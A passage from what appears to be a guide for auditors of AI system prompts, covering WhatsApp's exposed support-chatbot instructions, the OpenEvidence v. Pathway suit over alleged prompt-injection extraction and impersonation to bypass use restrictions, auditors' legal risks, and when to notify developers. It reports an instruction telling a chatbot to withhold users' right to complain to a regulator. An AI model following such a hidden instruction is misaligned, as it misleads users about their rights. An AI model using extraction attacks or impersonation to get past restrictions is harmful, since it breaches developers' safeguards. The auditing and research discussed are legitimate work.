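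WhatsApp's privacy policy for Europe, in force since 2 July 2026, says people can complain to the Irish data protection authority or any other competent one, according to Clubic's *WhatsApp masquait dans ses pages d'aide des instructions*. The note about deletion would keep this information from people who may well need it. It doesn't directly contradict the policy, though, because telling users about a right in a policy isn't a promise that the support chatbot will mention it.

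The note is harder to reconcile with WhatsApp's reply to the story. Its spokesman, Joshua Breckman, said the company is transparent with users about their data rights and how to exercise them, according to Infobae's *Un fallo expuso instrucciones secretas del chatbot de WhatsApp* (2026). He also said WhatsApp wants its support chatbots to give advice about WhatsApp and "not to offer legal advice". This is a reasonable defence of the note about lawyers, since few companies would want a chatbot to discuss their liability, but a poor one of the note about deletion. Mentioning that a regulator exists is hardly legal advice, and WhatsApp's own policy mentions one.

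Saltman writes that a locked-out user was told only to wait up to a year. The 365-day period applies only in the United States, so this overstates the wait for Europeans, who have the GDPR right to complain. He also assumes that the chatbot followed the note. As TecnoAndroid points out, Redact analysed the instructions and not the chatbot's answers, so it hasn't shown that any user received incomplete information.

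A fairly simple test would have been for several people in Europe to tell the support chatbot that they had lost their phones and wanted their accounts deleted, then ask whether any authority could help. If the chatbot named the regulator anyway, the note had little effect on its answer to that question.

It is also unclear which conversations included the notes. WhatsApp attached them to particular help pages, so the chatbot may have received each note only when its software fetched the corresponding page to answer a question. Other companies' chatbots could have fetched the same pages and followed the notes. Breckman didn't say how long the notes had been exposed or whether other chatbots had read them.

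Both notes were still on the pages on the evening of 15 October, but all 102 blocks were gone by the early hours of 18 October. Infobae reports that Meta removed them after WIRED contacted the company. Meta admitted that exposing the instructions was an error, but not that writing them was, so the chatbot may still be using them. Testers can still question the chatbot, but they can no longer check the instructions on the pages the same day. It would have been better to test the chatbot before anyone contacted Meta.

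### OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical

Redact read text that WhatsApp was sending to every visitor. Questioning a chatbot to get its prompt carries more legal risk, as a Massachusetts lawsuit illustrates. OpenEvidence, which runs an AI system that answers medical questions, sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, on 26 February 2025. The complaint (OpenEvidence, 2025) accuses Pathway of using stolen credentials and dozens of "prompt injection" attacks to take OpenEvidence's trade secrets. It uses that term for inputs that look legitimate but are meant to make the system reveal confidential information.

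OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway's co-founder, Louis Mullie, was trying to get the system's full prompt, including its worked examples. Pathway also allegedly impersonated a medical provider in Pensacola, Florida, to get around a restriction on non-medical use, according to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025).

The legal claims in the table come from Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) and Beck Reed Riden's *ChatGPT 5 and the Next Frontier in Trade Secret Law*. An auditor could also face some of these claims.

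| Claim | What it concerns, roughly | Relevance to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of trade secrets | Getting valuable secret information by improper means | Publishing a prompt could end its secrecy for good |
| Computer fraud | Using a computer system without authorisation | Borrowed or false credentials would be a serious risk |
| Breach of contract | Breaking terms that the user accepted | The terms may forbid extraction |
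| Getting around copyright protection | Defeating technical measures that guard copyrighted material | A developer might argue that its safeguards against extraction are such measures |
| Unfair or deceptive business practices | Dishonest conduct in trade, under Massachusetts law | A harder claim to bring against someone who isn't in business |

On 16 June 2025, Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case. According to JD Supra, it argued that OpenEvidence hadn't shown that anyone had accessed non-public information, and that questioning a system through its public interface is lawful reverse engineering. Pathway also said that it had obtained nothing, that the prompt was still confidential, and that it had only been benchmarking a competitor.

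Trade secret law doesn't protect information that other people can readily ascertain by proper means. In *Trade Secrets 2026*, the lawyers Gershenson and Pope (2026) ask how much protection remains if any authorised user can get proprietary information from a chatbot "just by asking for it". Ordinary software is a good analogy for OpenEvidence's side, because source code can remain a trade secret after a company has distributed the finished program.

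The owner must also have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. Gershenson and Pope discuss recent decisions in which courts gave weight to contractual and technical limits. A company that bans extraction in its terms and trains its model to refuse would therefore have a better case than one whose chatbot recites the prompt to anyone who asks. Anthropic could hardly claim that the core prompts on its website are secret, but it might claim that the blocks it doesn't publish are.

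The court never answered these questions in the Pathway case. OpenEvidence had sued Doximity over similar allegations in June 2025, and in August Doximity announced that it was buying Pathway. In October OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway suit and planned to pursue the allegations in its case against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). The dismissal was without prejudice, so OpenEvidence was free to sue again.

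OpenEvidence dropped its trade secret claims against Doximity too. Judge Richard Stearns allowed its claims of computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment to proceed, along with Doximity's counterclaims for defamation and false advertising, according to Bloomberg Law. The ruling didn't decide whether any of the allegations were true. On 15 October 2026 all three companies told the court they had reached a settlement in principle (Manganis, 2026, *Medical AI Platforms Report Settlement Amid Discovery Battle*). Unless the settlement falls through, these cases won't decide whether extracting a system prompt can be trade secret theft.

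An auditor who uses her own account and isn't building a rival product is in a much safer position than Pathway was. But she intends to publish the prompt, which puts her at a disadvantage compared with a competitor, who would normally keep it private. An extraction attempt can also lead to expensive litigation even if it fails. Pathway said it had obtained nothing, but it still spent eight months as a defendant.

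### Terms of use and safe harbours

Breach of contract is the claim auditors should worry about most, because it doesn't require the prompt to be secret or the auditor to be a competitor. Besides the possible restrictions on benchmarking that Abraham and Bucknall found, such a claim could rest on terms against reverse engineering. If Alder forbids users to "discover the underlying components" of its service, it could plausibly argue that its system prompt is one of them. Whether a court would enforce such a term against a researcher may depend on the country and on how the researcher accepted it.

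Alder would probably suspend her accounts before it sued her. Suspending them would take little effort and could ruin an audit that needs hundreds of accounts. If volunteers are lending their accounts, she should warn them that they could lose their saved chats and paid subscriptions. Software that impersonates many users carries an extra risk where the terms ban false details or multiple accounts.

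Some AI researchers have proposed safe harbours to reduce these risks. A developer would promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for good-faith research that follows agreed rules. An auditor protected in this way could keep her access while giving the developer the full method needed to replicate her findings.

Under a safe harbour, an independent body should settle disputes about what counts as good faith. If Alder alone decided, it could withdraw protection from anyone whose findings embarrass it. The rules would also need to mention system prompts, because a promise limited to security research might not cover an auditor looking for political bias. No reasonable safe harbour would protect someone who used stolen credentials, as OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway did.

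### The case for keeping prompts secret

Neumann and colleagues list three reasons developers keep system prompts secret: to protect proprietary information, to limit prompt injection and extraction, and to preserve safety constraints. The commercial reason is strongest for small companies that build on somebody else's model. Such a company may have spent months testing its prompt, and have little else that a competitor couldn't buy. In its original complaint, quoted by JD Supra, OpenEvidence called these instructions a "proprietary and extremely valuable asset". If anyone could copy them, companies would have less reason to test them.

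The safety argument for keeping prompts secret is also stronger than critics sometimes allow. Someone with the exact prompt can test thousands of ways around its rules on the same model through an API, without the developer's app detecting the attempts. Even a routine customer-service rule can have a security purpose. WhatsApp may have good reason not to delete accounts by hand when it can't verify who is asking, and publishing the details of such checks could help someone impersonate an account's owner.

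These arguments justify keeping some passages secret, but not a secret instruction to mislead users or hide their rights. A thief would gain nothing from knowing that WhatsApp's chatbot must not mention regulators, and a competitor would gain very little. Anthropic chose to publish its core prompts, which also suggests that a company can disclose a good deal without losing its business.

An auditor can respect legitimate reasons for keeping a prompt confidential by publishing only part of it. She could quote the disputed line with the sentences around it, and show the complete text to a second team. If she withholds a passage, she should say roughly how long it is and why she left it out.

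### When to give notice

An auditor should most clearly give notice before publishing when publication could harm someone other than the developer. If her method depends on a security flaw, such as the plugin flaw that exposed the prompts of 219 websites, she should wait to publish until the software's maker has had a fair chance to fix it. If the text contains access keys or personal data, she should report them and never publish them.

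An auditor who plans to accuse a developer of breaking its published rules should also give it notice. A few days is usually enough, because a developer can delete a line from a prompt the same day. The developer may be able to show from its logs that the line came from a test or from another company. Its reply may also confirm part of the auditor's account, as statements from xAI and OpenAI confirmed parts of users' accounts in 2025. If the instruction is putting people in immediate danger, the auditor should tell the developer and the public at the same time.

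She should finish her extractions and behaviour tests, save the record and post its hash before she writes to the developer, because the developer may remove the line as soon as it gets her message. The removal can also be evidence that the line was real. Suppose the Harbour line came up in 50 of 60 sessions before she contacted Alder and in none of 60 the day after, while the rest of the prompt still came out unchanged. That would suggest the model hadn't invented the line, since an invented line would be unlikely to disappear that day unless Alder had also changed the model or started filtering that sentence. She can check for a change in the model by repeating her control runs, and for a filter by asking the assistant to repeat the sentence.
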